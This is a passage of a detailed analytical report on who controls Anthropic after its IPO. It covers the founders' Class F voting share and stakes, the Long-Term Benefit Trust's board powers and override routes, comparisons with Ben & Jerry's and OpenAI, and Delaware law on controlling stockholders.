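The Class F share also carries the power to fill the three board seats that the trust does not control. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of them. Reuters reported that when it saw the prospectus in September, Anthropic had not yet named the third director.

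Reuters also contrasted Anthropic with SpaceX, whose IPO concentrated power in Elon Musk. Dario Amodei needs the agreement of three other founders to direct the Class F share, so he and his sister can't direct it by themselves. But all seven founders work at the company, and he is its chief executive, so the group is less independent of him than outside shareholders would be.

### How much the founders own

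The seven founders left OpenAI and started Anthropic in January 2021, and they still own almost equal stakes. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists their holdings at the end of September, taken from the prospectus. The last column shows the value of those holdings at the IPO price.

| Founder | Role | Shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | 244.2 million | $20.3 billion |
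| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability research | 242.9 million | $20.2 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | 242.4 million | $20.1 billion |
| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | 242.3 million | $20.1 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | President and chair of the board | 241.4 million | $20.0 billion |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 240.6 million | $20.0 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | 231.8 million | $19.2 billion |

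These add up to 1.69 billion shares, including about 20 million that the founders could acquire within 60 days through options and stock awards. The founders may also have sold some shares in the IPO, since the October filing lists all seven as selling stockholders, but all the sellers together sold only 23.6 million. The founders therefore have about 1.65 billion shares that they can vote now.

The founder share as a percentage of the company depends on which shares are counted in the total. Lichtenberg's figure of roughly 10% uses a fully diluted count. Anthropic said that the 846.8 million shares in its Public Benefit Fund were 5% of its fully diluted shares in June, which implies a total of 16.9 billion. Adding the 1.10 billion shares that Anthropic issued in the IPO and the 313 million it sold to partners gives about 18.4 billion.

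The IPO valuation is a check on that number. At $83 a share, 18.4 billion shares are worth $1.52 trillion. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, put the valuation at $1.5 trillion, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) confirms that this figure is fully diluted.

Far fewer shares exist today than the fully diluted count includes. In its 10 November filing, Anthropic expected to have 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the offering, according to Bot Mutiny. It then sold 302 million more than planned, which raises the total to 13.39 billion. It is unclear whether the original figure included the shares for partners. If it didn't, the total would be 13.70 billion. Employees' options and stock awards account for about 2.8 billion of the gap between the total and the fully diluted count. Most of the rest is probably stock that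 Amazon would receive by converting its loans to Anthropic into shares.

The founders thus own about 12% of the existing shares and about 9% of the fully diluted total. Their stake will fall towards 9% as employees collect their shares and Amazon converts its loans.

### The wedge before and after the founders' gifts

The founders' own Class A shares add to the votes they get from Class F. If *a* is their fraction of all the Class A and Class N shares, and for simplicity every one of those shares has a vote, then:

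Founders' share of the vote = 0.501 + 0.499*a*

Subtracting their ownership, *a*, gives the wedge:

Wedge = 0.501 × (1 − *a*)

The table uses the higher count of 13.7 billion shares. Each founder has pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity to charitable causes, and the second row assumes they have given away that full 80% to recipients who vote independently. The third row uses Lichtenberg's report that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in the LLC. Each founder would then have nearly 5 million shares left, based on present holdings.

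| Founders' combined holding | Share of the company | Share of the vote | Wedge | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now: 1.65 billion shares | 12.0% | 56.1% | 44.1 points | $137 billion |
| After giving away 80%: 330 million | 2.4% | 51.3% | 48.9 points | $27 billion |
| After giving away 98%: 33 million | 0.24% | 50.2% | 50.0 points | $2.7 billion |

These figures slightly understate the founders' votes because Class N shares have no votes. If a quarter of the shares were Class N, the founders would have 16% of the Class A votes and 58.1% of all votes. Simply subtracting a stake of about 10% from 50.1% gives a wedge of only about 40 points, because it leaves out the founders' Class A votes.

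The gap between the founders' share of the vote and their share of the equity grows as they give stock away. They would have lost their majority by making their pledged gifts if their shares had carried ten votes each. With Class F shares, the seven founders could give away stock worth about $110 billion and lose less than five percentage points of the vote.

The founders might lose less voting power than that. Dario Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. Lichtenberg explains that Amodei no longer owns those shares but still votes them under proxy agreements. Among the contracts filed with the prospectus, Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that give Amodei the votes of charitable shareholders. The number of shares is tiny so far, but if the founders made the same arrangement for everything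 they have pledged, they would keep 56.1% of the vote while owning 2.4% of the company.

Those votes would make no difference whenever four founders agreed, because Class F would already decide the outcome. In a deadlock, the Class A vote decides, and the founders could cast about an eighth or more of the Class A votes.

The people who bought shares in the IPO have a smaller share of the votes than of the company. They paid $93.5 billion for about 8% of the company, which gives them about 4% of the votes on the same simple assumption that all ordinary shares vote.

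### Anthropic's reasons and its warnings to investors

Anthropic's main stated reason for the arrangement is its confidence in the seven people. In the prospectus, the company calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also says it has a "low-ego, truth-seeking" culture in which safety and capability reinforce each other.

Anthropic says it chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety, and it cites this choice as evidence that it will give up revenue for its purpose. Reuters adds that the company limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities.

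These decisions are reasonable evidence about the founders' priorities, but weaker evidence that the founders need Class F, because Anthropic made both before the share existed. The company has to argue that shareholders in a listed company would press harder than its private investors did. Its confidence in these seven people is also a poor reason to trust their successors, who can take their places in the LLC.

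Anthropic warns that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote". The word "generally" leaves room for at least two exceptions: a deadlock among the founders, and an amendment that would harm the special rights of Class A. Delaware law gives Class A a separate vote on such an amendment. The founders' Class F share would not count in that vote, but their own Class A shares would.

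Anthropic also warns that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests over any time frame and reduce the value of their shares. This goes further than the usual argument that founders who have secure control can ignore quarterly results and earn more in the long run. Investors who buy the stock accept that the company may choose to earn less even in the long run.

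How often Anthropic would do so is harder to judge from the filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the company is trying to present a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is a poor place to look for such commitments, since a company selling shares has reason to reassure buyers about profits, and its lawyers have reason to warn about every possible risk.

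Reuters contrasts Anthropic's optimism about its leaders with Meta's experience. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and for years the company resisted outside shareholders who called for more caution on children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue.

### Ben Mann's exclusion

Benjamin Mann left OpenAI with the group that founded Anthropic and has worked at the company since its founding in January 2021, but he has no part in the Founder LLC. He now co-leads Anthropic Labs, the company's experimental arm. Anthropic says in a footnote to its prospectus that he is "often referred to as a co-founder" but will not take part in deciding how to vote the Class F share. The prospectus's other references to co-founders do not include him.

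Anthropic has not used the word "co-founder" consistently. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) draws on reporting by the San Francisco Standard. Anthropic called Mann a co-founder in an announcement on 14 October, less than two weeks before it published the prospectus. But in 2024 Dario Amodei said the company had seven co-founders, and that December seven people appeared in a company video billed as a conversation with the co-founders. A spokesperson told the Standard that Mann's role had not changed and that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

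The seven had therefore appeared as a group well before the IPO, so Anthropic does not seem to have removed Mann at the last minute. Whatever the reason for leaving him out, seven founders always produce a majority if they all vote yes or no, while eight could split 4–4, and the decision would then pass to the Class A holders. With eight founders, a majority would also have required five votes instead of four.

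The prospectus omits Mann from its table of holdings, so his stake is not public. He can vote any Class A shares he owns, like any other holder. He also appears to qualify for the employees' Class E shares, which Anthropic withholds only from those it counts as co-founders.

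## Founders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and who can overrule whom

Anthropic's founders can win almost any general shareholder vote, but those votes fill only three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors. If the founders and the trust had a lasting disagreement, the outcome would depend on who can change or end the trust.

### The trustees and their directors

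Anthropic announced the trust in 2023. It is a purpose trust, meaning it has an aim instead of named beneficiaries, and its aim matches the company's public benefit. Anthropic described it at the time as an independent body of five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees own no stock in the company, so they don't gain or lose money when the share price changes.

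The trust's Class T share carries no vote on matters put to shareholders generally, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so the trustees cannot vote on an ordinary merger.

The trust gained its seats gradually. Kingston, a business ethics professor, points out that it reached a majority on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. The majority ended within weeks, when Jay Kreps resigned from the board in May, and loops reported on 7 October that the trust had still not filled the seat. That left the trust with three of the six sitting directors, and the charter in force at the time let the chief executive break ties. For more than four months, the trust could have regained its majority by making one appointment.

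Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Lichtenberg reported that they had filled four of their five seats in late October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined that month.

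The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that this could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Because trustees pick their successors, the founders' influence could fade, or it could last if trustees choose people like themselves.

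Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The present membership supports his view, since all four members have run or advised serious institutions but none became known for work in AI safety. That gap matters more for judging whether a particular model is too dangerous to release than for choosing competent directors.

### What the trustees can and cannot do

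Anthropic must notify the trust before taking certain major actions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The notice gives the trustees time to raise objections with the directors they elected, but does not let them veto the action.

The trust can stop company decisions only indirectly, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes it as able to stop them. According to the prospectus, as reported in Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

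Suppose the trustees believe Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model. They can advise the company to wait. If management goes ahead, the trustees can ask their four directors to call a board vote, but those directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders and must use their own judgment. If the directors refuse, the trustees can replace them with people who agree. That could take weeks, but a company can release a model in an afternoon. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for the board to decide on such a release.

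Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because of the independent trust's power over the board, not because of the founders' share, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. That status exempts the company from the rule that normally keeps insiders off the committee that handles board nominations, and it uses the exemption to give a seat to Daniela Amodei, one of the founders.

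### The employees' Class E shares

The employees' Class E shares can vote only on limited matters, which Popular AI calls "specified protections". These probably include the trust itself, because Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust "with the employees", which would require the employees to have a vote on it. If he is right, Class E stops the founders from dismantling the trust by themselves.

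How much protection this offers depends on how independent the staff are. The founders run the company and have a large say over careers. Employees also own ordinary stock and options worth a great deal, so they would lose money if the trust held back a profitable product. But many of them joined Anthropic because of its stated purpose, and they know more than any outside shareholder about whether a dispute over safety is serious.

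### How the trust can be changed or ended

Two documents protect the trust. The charter creates the Class T share and its powers, and the trust agreement governs the trustees who hold it.

The charter is hard to change without the trust's consent. An amendment has to start with the board, where the trust's directors have four of seven votes. As the only Class T holder, the trust would also vote separately, as a class, on any amendment that harmed its special rights. The pre-IPO charter had a procedure for turning Class T into ordinary stock, but loops found that it required the trust's agreement and large majorities of several other classes. Loops concluded that any way to bypass the trustees had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

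Anthropic always intended stockholders to be able to overrule the trustees. The trust's lawyers, in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), described this supermajority power as a safeguard and said that the required supermajority would grow over time. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the company's description of "failsafe" provisions that allow changes to the trust "without the consent of the Trustees". According to the same post, an earlier charter set the threshold at 85% of the voting power or, alternatively, approval by separate groups of shareholders.

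Before Anthropic published its prospectus, the Financial Times reported the same 85% figure. This seems to contradict Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, that founders and employees are enough. Both could be correct if the rule after the IPO still allows either a very large majority of all votes or a separate vote by founders and employees. The founders would need most of the public vote for the first route but none of it for the second. The two routes are an inference from the older charter, and the current terms may differ.

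The 85% route also depends on whether Class F counts towards the total. Let *f* be the founders' share of the votes that count and *q* the threshold. The fraction of everyone else's votes that the founders need is:

(*q* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

With Class F included, the founders have about 56.1% of the votes. To reach 85%, they need (0.85 − 0.561)/(1 − 0.561), or 65.8%, of the remaining votes. The table again assumes that every Class A and Class N share has a vote.

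| Votes that count towards the 85% | Founders' share | Fraction of other votes the founders need | Most that the others can reach without the founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes, now | 56.1% | 65.8% | 43.9% |
| All votes, after the founders give away 80% of their stock | 51.3% | 69.2% | 48.7% |
| Ordinary shares only, now | 12.0% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Ordinary shares only, after the gifts | 2.4% | 84.6% | 97.6% |

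If the 85% applies to all outstanding votes, shareholders who don't vote count as opposed, which makes it harder for the founders to win the roughly two-thirds of the outside vote they need. If holders of 70% of the outside shares voted, the founders would need 94% of those holders' votes.

The last column matters more to investors. If Class F counts, outsiders can never reach 85% without the founders. If it does not, outsiders could reach 85% today, but only if they voted almost unanimously. Even that may overstate their chances, because Class N shares normally have no vote. If a quarter of the shares are Class N, the founders hold 16% of the ordinary votes and everyone else combined holds 84%, just short of the threshold.

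### Dismissing the chief executive

If the trust's four directors voted to dismiss Dario Amodei, they would win four to three even if every director elected by the founders opposed them. The founders could not use their 50.1% of the votes to stop the dismissal, because shareholders cannot order the board to keep a chief executive and the founders cannot remove the trust's directors without cause.

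Amodei would lose his job but keep his Class A shares and his seat on the board, which the founders fill. He could still argue against the decision at board meetings.

The trust needs the votes of all four of its directors for this. With one of those seats vacant, as in October, the vote could end three to three. Under the old charter, the chief executive could not break a tie when he had a conflict of interest, as he surely would here, but a tied motion fails anyway.

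The founders could respond by trying to end the trust and electing a new board. In Mowshowitz's view, they would need the employees' support to do that, so the two sides would compete for it. The trust can therefore dismiss a chief executive who has lost the staff's confidence, but if it dismissed a popular one, the founders might succeed in ending it.

### The founders against the trust

Under the ordinary procedure, the founders cannot abolish the trust without its consent. The board must first propose a charter amendment, and the founders cannot make it do so. They can win the general shareholder vote on the amendment, but the trust can then use its Class T share to block it.

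Four founders can direct the Class F share, so the override process could begin even if three of the seven wanted to keep the trust. On the 85% route, those three could make the override harder by voting their own Class A shares against it. They own about three-sevenths of the founders' 12%, which is 2.6% of all votes with Class F included. The other four would then need almost 72% of the votes held by outsiders, up from 66% if all seven founders voted together.

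Large index funds and asset managers would probably hold many of those votes. Some might vote to remove the trust because it can put safety ahead of profit, while others might vote to keep it because they see it as the only check on the founders. Holders of just over a third of the outside votes could block the change.

None of this applies if founders and employees can act without public shareholders' votes. The founders would then have to persuade their employees, but not outside investors.

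If the trust ended, the directors would still be bound by the company's stated purpose. According to the filing, as reported by KSL, they would have to follow the charter's "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose" even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T stock. But different people would choose the directors, who have wide discretion in balancing that purpose against profit.

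### Public shareholders against both

Outside shareholders have at most 43.9% of the general vote. Even if they all decide that the founders have too much power and the trust is wasting their money, they cannot elect a director, propose a charter amendment or reach 85%.

The investors' best chance is a split among the founders, because mirror voting would then let a large public majority determine how the Class F share is voted. If three founders sided with the investors, three opposed them and one abstained, the investors would need about 91% of the outside votes to reach 85% overall, assuming the mirror rule applies to this kind of vote. They still could not cancel Class F without its holder's consent.

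Public shareholders can sometimes stop the founders from removing the trust, but they cannot remove the founders or the trust on their own. Their main remedy, apart from going to court, is to sell their shares.

### Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI's board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a mission guardian, a body that can override investors to serve a company's stated purpose. Fried and Reiter's 2026 paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben and Jerry's Risk* compares Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all have such guardians. At the first two, the guardian's use of its power ended badly.

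When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let Ben & Jerry's keep an independent board to protect its social mission. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states have laws against boycotts of Israel or of territory it controls, and some of their pension funds sold Unilever shares. The cost of the decision fell on Unilever's shareholders, who had no vote on it.

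In June 2022 Unilever sold the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel to its local licensee, who continued the sales. The independent board sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the two sides settled that December. The board had cost investors money without getting the result it wanted.

OpenAI's crisis was much faster. At the time, a nonprofit board controlled the company, and investors had no vote on who sat on it. On 17 November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned four days later, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

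Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. The firing is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a guardian stops a dangerous project. It is better evidence about the limits of legal power, because the directors had the right to dismiss Altman but the company's value depended on people who could leave.

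If Mowshowitz is right about the override, a leader of Anthropic and the staff loyal to him would have a lawful way to defeat the trust. They might not need threats, which OpenAI's leader and his loyal staff used to defeat its board from outside the company's formal rules.

### Who can use an investor override

According to Fortune (2026), Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic the better model because a supermajority of its investors can end the trust's control, not because it has resolved the tension between mission and profit.

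The argument for such an override is that someone has to be able to stop a guardian that is wrong. Investors should also be more willing to fund the company if they know they can remove a ruinous guardian. Without a formal procedure, they may turn to the kinds of pressure that Unilever and OpenAI's backers used, which give the advantage to whoever can do the most damage. A high threshold still protects the guardian in ordinary disputes, since 85% of shareholders are unlikely to agree to an override over a modest loss.

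A serious objection to letting investors override the Trust is that the Trust is most useful when the right decision is extremely expensive, which is when nearly all investors might want to remove it. If Anthropic had to give up half its value to avoid a catastrophe, investors could override the decision to do so. Trustees who expected to lose such a vote might not try to make that decision.

Fortune described the paper in June, months before Anthropic published the terms of the founders' share. That share undermines the paper's case. If Class F counts towards the supermajority, investors no longer have an override of their own. They can at most block the founders from using one, and on Mowshowitz's reading they can't do even that. If only ordinary shares count, investors formally still have an override, but the founders' own stock is nearly enough to block it until they give most of that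 stock away.

The founders share some of the investors' interests, since they too would lose a lot of money if the trust destroyed the company's value. But they are also the executives whom the trust might want to dismiss, so they would be most likely to use an override when the trust tried to discipline them. A body whose main job is to oversee the founders should not need their permission to act.

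Class F does help with the objection about catastrophe. If the founders agreed with the trust that a model was too dangerous, they could protect the trust from investors, however much money was at stake. The trust is safest when the founders agree with it, but that is also when it adds least to what they could do on their own.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI has since kept its nonprofit in control and given it clearer powers. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes the company's earlier structure, which combined a controlling nonprofit with caps on investors' returns and a legal duty to put safety ahead of profit. A late-2024 plan to change this structure drew public criticism and appeals to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI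 Foundation.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it appoints and removes | All | Four of seven |
| Stake in the company | 26% | None |
| Direct power to halt a model's release | Yes, through its safety committee | No |

On paper, OpenAI's foundation has stronger oversight powers than the Long-Term Benefit Trust. No other shareholder elects a separate group of directors, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. An agreement with California's attorney general records both powers, so the attorney general has an interest in whether OpenAI respects them.

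Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board they are supposed to oversee, which weakens their oversight. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation's 26% stake adds to the temptation, although the money would go to charitable work and not to the directors. By contrast, none of Anthropic's four trustees sits on the company's board.

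OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap between its foundation's board and its company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

In routine cases, Altman or someone he designates still decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal group. The committee steps in only if it notices a problem and chooses to intervene. The foundation's powers could also change. One person interviewed by Fortune said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

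## What a controlling founder or group owes other shareholders

Ordinary shareholders may vote for purely selfish reasons, but a shareholder who controls the company may not use that control to take money from the others. Suppose Tern's founders, with 52.6% of the votes and 10% of the stock, also own a software firm worth $60 million, and they get Tern to buy it for $100 million. Tern overpays them by $40 million. As holders of a tenth of Tern's stock, they bear only $4 million of that loss, so they gain $36 million at the other shareholders' expense. The other shareholders cannot outvote the founders, so their recourse is to sue.

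### Who counts as a controller

Since March 2025, section 144 of Delaware's General Corporation Law has defined a controlling stockholder. A person can qualify in any of three ways:

- owning or controlling a majority of the votes in general elections of directors, or in the election of directors who together hold most of the board's votes
- having the right, by contract or otherwise, to choose a majority of the board
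- holding at least a third of those votes along with managerial authority, if the two together give the person power equivalent to a majority holder's

The one-third minimum is new. In 2018 the Court of Chancery allowed a lawsuit to proceed on the theory that Elon Musk controlled Tesla with 22.1% of its stock, a stake that would now be too small. Palantir's founders hold just under half the votes, but they probably count as controlling under the third test because two of them run the company.

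A control group is two or more shareholders who control the company together, but not individually, because of an "agreement, arrangement, or understanding". In *Sheldon v. Pinto Technology Ventures* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court required a legally significant connection between them, such as a contract to work towards a shared goal, and not just votes cast the same way. Three founders who have signed a voting agreement can therefore be a control group, but three funds are not one just because each happens to favour the same merger.

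### Are Anthropic's founders a group?

The Founder LLC appears to meet the first test because it has 50.1% of the votes in Anthropic's general elections. The Long-Term Benefit Trust also meets the test because it elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic may therefore have two controlling stockholders, each answerable for how it uses its power.

The seven founders behind the LLC also fit the definition of a control group. Each owns less than 2% of the company, and a contract among them determines how the LLC votes. Popular AI describes them as acting "as a group". They still fit the definition despite the mirror-voting rule for deadlocks, which applies only when they fail to agree.

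A founder probably could not avoid fiduciary duties, meaning duties to look after others' interests, by arguing that the LLC is a separate legal person and that it, not the founder, owns the stock. In *In re USACafes* (1991), the Court of Chancery held that people who run an entity with fiduciary duties cannot use it to enrich themselves at the expense of those to whom it owes the duties.

The seven founders are not all equally liable just because they belong to the group. If four voted for an abusive deal and three voted against it, the three would face little liability unless they shared in the proceeds. Dario and Daniela Amodei also owe duties as directors, and any founder who is a corporate officer owes duties as an officer, regardless of how the LLC votes.

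### Business judgment and entire fairness

The outcome of a lawsuit often depends on how closely the court examines the challenged decision. Under the business judgment standard, the court presumes that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and believed they were helping the company. A challenger who cannot rebut that presumption loses unless the decision was irrational. Under the entire fairness standard, the defendants normally have to prove that both the price and the process were fair.

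If a court reviewed Tern's purchase under business judgment, it would not ask whether the software firm was worth $60 million. Under entire fairness, the two sides' experts would argue about that question. A judge can often dismiss a business judgment case before trial, while entire fairness cases tend to go to trial or settle.

Courts apply the entire fairness standard to a controlled company's decision only when the controller is on both sides of a deal or gets a benefit that other stockholders do not share. If Anthropic delayed a profitable model for safety reasons, the founders' shares would lose value along with everyone else's, so a court would normally defer to the board under the business judgment rule. If the company bought a startup that four of the founders owned, the court would examine the purchase much more closely.

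### Two approvals, and then one

A controller can avoid entire fairness review by leaving the decision to people with no stake in its side of the deal. In *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), the financier Ronald Perelman's holding company owned 43% of M&F Worldwide and wanted the rest. It offered $24 a share and promised at the outset to proceed only if an independent committee and a majority of the other stockholders both approved. The committee negotiated the price up to $25, and holders of about 65% of the minority's shares voted in favour.

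The Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule. It reasoned that the two approvals together resembled a bargain between strangers, because the committee could negotiate or refuse a deal, and the stockholders could reject any deal it accepted.

*In re Match Group* (2024) extended beyond buyouts the requirement for two approvals, one from a committee of directors and one from the minority stockholders. Match, which owns dating apps, had separated from its controller, IAC, on terms that stockholders said favoured IAC. The defendants argued that one approval was enough because IAC was not buying out the minority. The court held that any deal giving a controller a special benefit needed both approvals to qualify for business judgment review. A single approval only moved the burden of proof to the challenger. Every committee member also had to be independent.

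Match and other rulings worried companies, and some considered leaving Delaware. The legislature responded with Senate Bill 21, which became law in March 2025. Klehr Harrison (2026), a law firm, lists Match among the decisions that led to the bill. Most controller deals now need only one of the two approvals, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke explains. Going-private deals, in which a controller buys out the public shareholders, still need both.

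| Approval obtained | Match Group rule (2024) | Most controller deals since March 2025 | Going-private deals since March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Defendants must prove fairness | Deal must be fair | Deal must be fair |
| Independent committee only | Challenger must prove unfairness | Protected | Deal must be fair |
| Disinterested stockholders only | Challenger must prove unfairness | Protected | Deal must be fair |
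| Both | Business judgment | Protected | Protected |

A court can neither block a protected deal nor award damages over it, according to Cooley (2026). The committee must have the power to negotiate and to reject the deal, and it must act in good faith and without gross negligence.

The bill also made the stockholder vote easier to win. The deal in M&F Worldwide needed a majority of all the minority's shares, but the statute requires only a majority of the votes cast by disinterested stockholders. If outsiders voted 60 million of their 90 million Tern shares on the software purchase, just over 30 million votes in favor would now be enough, instead of just over 45 million. If the founders used committee approval instead, the outsiders might not get a vote.

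In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, stockholders challenged the law, arguing that it took away the Court of Chancery's constitutional power to grant equitable relief and wiped out existing claims. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026, in a unanimous opinion that the law firm Paul Weiss attributes to Justice Traynor. According to JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*, the court reasoned that stockholders can still sue for breach of duty because the statute changes the standards and remedies without abolishing the claims. That difference has little practical value for a stockholder whose case falls within the safe harbour.

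A buyout with both approvals is now very hard to challenge. On 4 December 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit over the investment firm Silver Lake's purchase of the software company Zuora at $10 a share, as InvestmentNews' *Delaware court tosses stockholder challenge to Silver Lake's Zuora deal* (2026) reports. The suit also named Zuora's founder and chief executive.

At Anthropic, the directors the trust elects would be the natural committee to review a deal with the founders. The founders cannot remove them without cause, whereas most controllers can replace committee members at the next election. If the company chose a stockholder vote instead, neither the Class F share nor the founders' Class A shares would count.

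### The duty that comes with voting

A controller can also harm other shareholders without making a deal with the company. The investor Edward Lampert controlled Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, whose Hometown business was struggling. A board committee wanted to liquidate that business and keep the healthier Outlet stores. Lampert thought this would destroy value. He used his votes to adopt a bylaw that hindered the plan, then replaced two of the committee's three members (Morris James, 2024).

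In January 2024 Vice Chancellor Laster ruled that a controller who votes to "change the status quo" owes duties to the company and its other stockholders. Young Conaway's *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* describes these as duties not to harm the company or those stockholders intentionally or through gross negligence. They are less demanding than a director's duties, because a controller voting as a stockholder need not promote the company's best interests.

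A controller remains free to refuse to sell its shares, vote against a proposal or not vote at all. According to Jones Day (2024), a controller that votes for a change must show that it acted in good faith for a legitimate objective, had a reasonable basis for thinking the action was necessary and chose reasonable means.

Lampert passed this test because he acted to stop a liquidation he believed would hurt everyone. But he then bought out the minority in a deal negotiated with the one remaining committee member, which Laster found unfair. Laster awarded the other stockholders more than $18 million, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Holds Stockholder Conduct Did Not Breach Fiduciary Duties* (2024).

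Under this ruling, Anthropic's founders could reject a merger without explaining themselves to a court. Using the Class F share to help end the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be different, because it would change the status quo. If they did so a week after the trust's directors had dismissed Dario Amodei, they would have to show a legitimate objective other than saving his job. The test is less certain if no conflict is under way. Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Identifies Fiduciary Duties and Standard of Review* notes that Laster did not decide which standard applies when a controller changes the status quo on such a "clear day".

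Senate Bill 21 weakened this duty a year later. Controllers no longer owe damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, though they can still owe them for disloyalty or bad faith. The safest time to challenge a reckless vote is therefore before it takes effect, when a court can still stop it.

### Google, Facebook and CBS

Founders have often tried to strengthen their control after listing. In 2012 Google proposed to slow the dilution of Page and Brin's votes by giving every stockholder one non-voting Class C share for each share they held. Page and Brin had enough votes to approve the plan themselves.

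Other stockholders sued, and the two sides settled in June 2013, just before trial. The settlement let Google issue the Class C shares and left the founders' control intact, but Google promised compensation for the lost votes if Class C traded, on average, at least 1% below Class A in its first year. The payment rose with the discount, and Google paid about $522 million in 2015. It also accepted tighter procedures for waiving the limits on how the founders could sell Class C shares while keeping their voting shares.

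Facebook proposed a similar plan in 2016, with two non-voting shares for each existing share. It would have let Mark Zuckerberg sell or give away two-thirds of his holding to fund his philanthropy without losing a vote. Stockholders sued, and text messages disclosed in the case showed that Marc Andreessen, a member of the committee negotiating with Zuckerberg, had advised him on how to win over the other members. Facebook abandoned the plan in September 2017, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify. He said the stock had risen so much that he could fund his philanthropy and keep control without it.

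Zuckerberg gave up the plan, but Facebook had spent more than $20 million on its defence and paid the stockholders' lawyers more than $68 million. Another stockholder then sued to make Zuckerberg and other directors repay the company. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the suit in 2021 because the stockholder should first have asked the board to bring it, so Facebook's shareholders as a whole bore the cost.

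In May 2018, the independent directors of the broadcaster CBS tried to take voting control away from National Amusements, Shari Redstone's family company. National Amusements owned about 10% of CBS and had about 80% of the votes. The directors feared that Redstone would force a merger with Viacom, which her family also controlled. They planned to give every stockholder extra voting shares, which would have cut National Amusements' vote to roughly 20%.

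The directors asked the Court of Chancery to stop Redstone from interfering before they voted. National Amusements responded by changing the bylaws to require 90% of directors to approve a dividend. Chancellor Bouchard refused the directors' request, reasoning that a controller is entitled to protect its control and that the directors could challenge any abuse afterwards. The board approved the dividend by 11 votes to 3, subject to the court's approval, but CBS dropped it in a settlement that September. The court never decided whether directors may dilute a controller to protect the other stockholders.

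Anthropic's directors could not even attempt this, because the Class F share's percentage is fixed.

### Cloudflare and Meta

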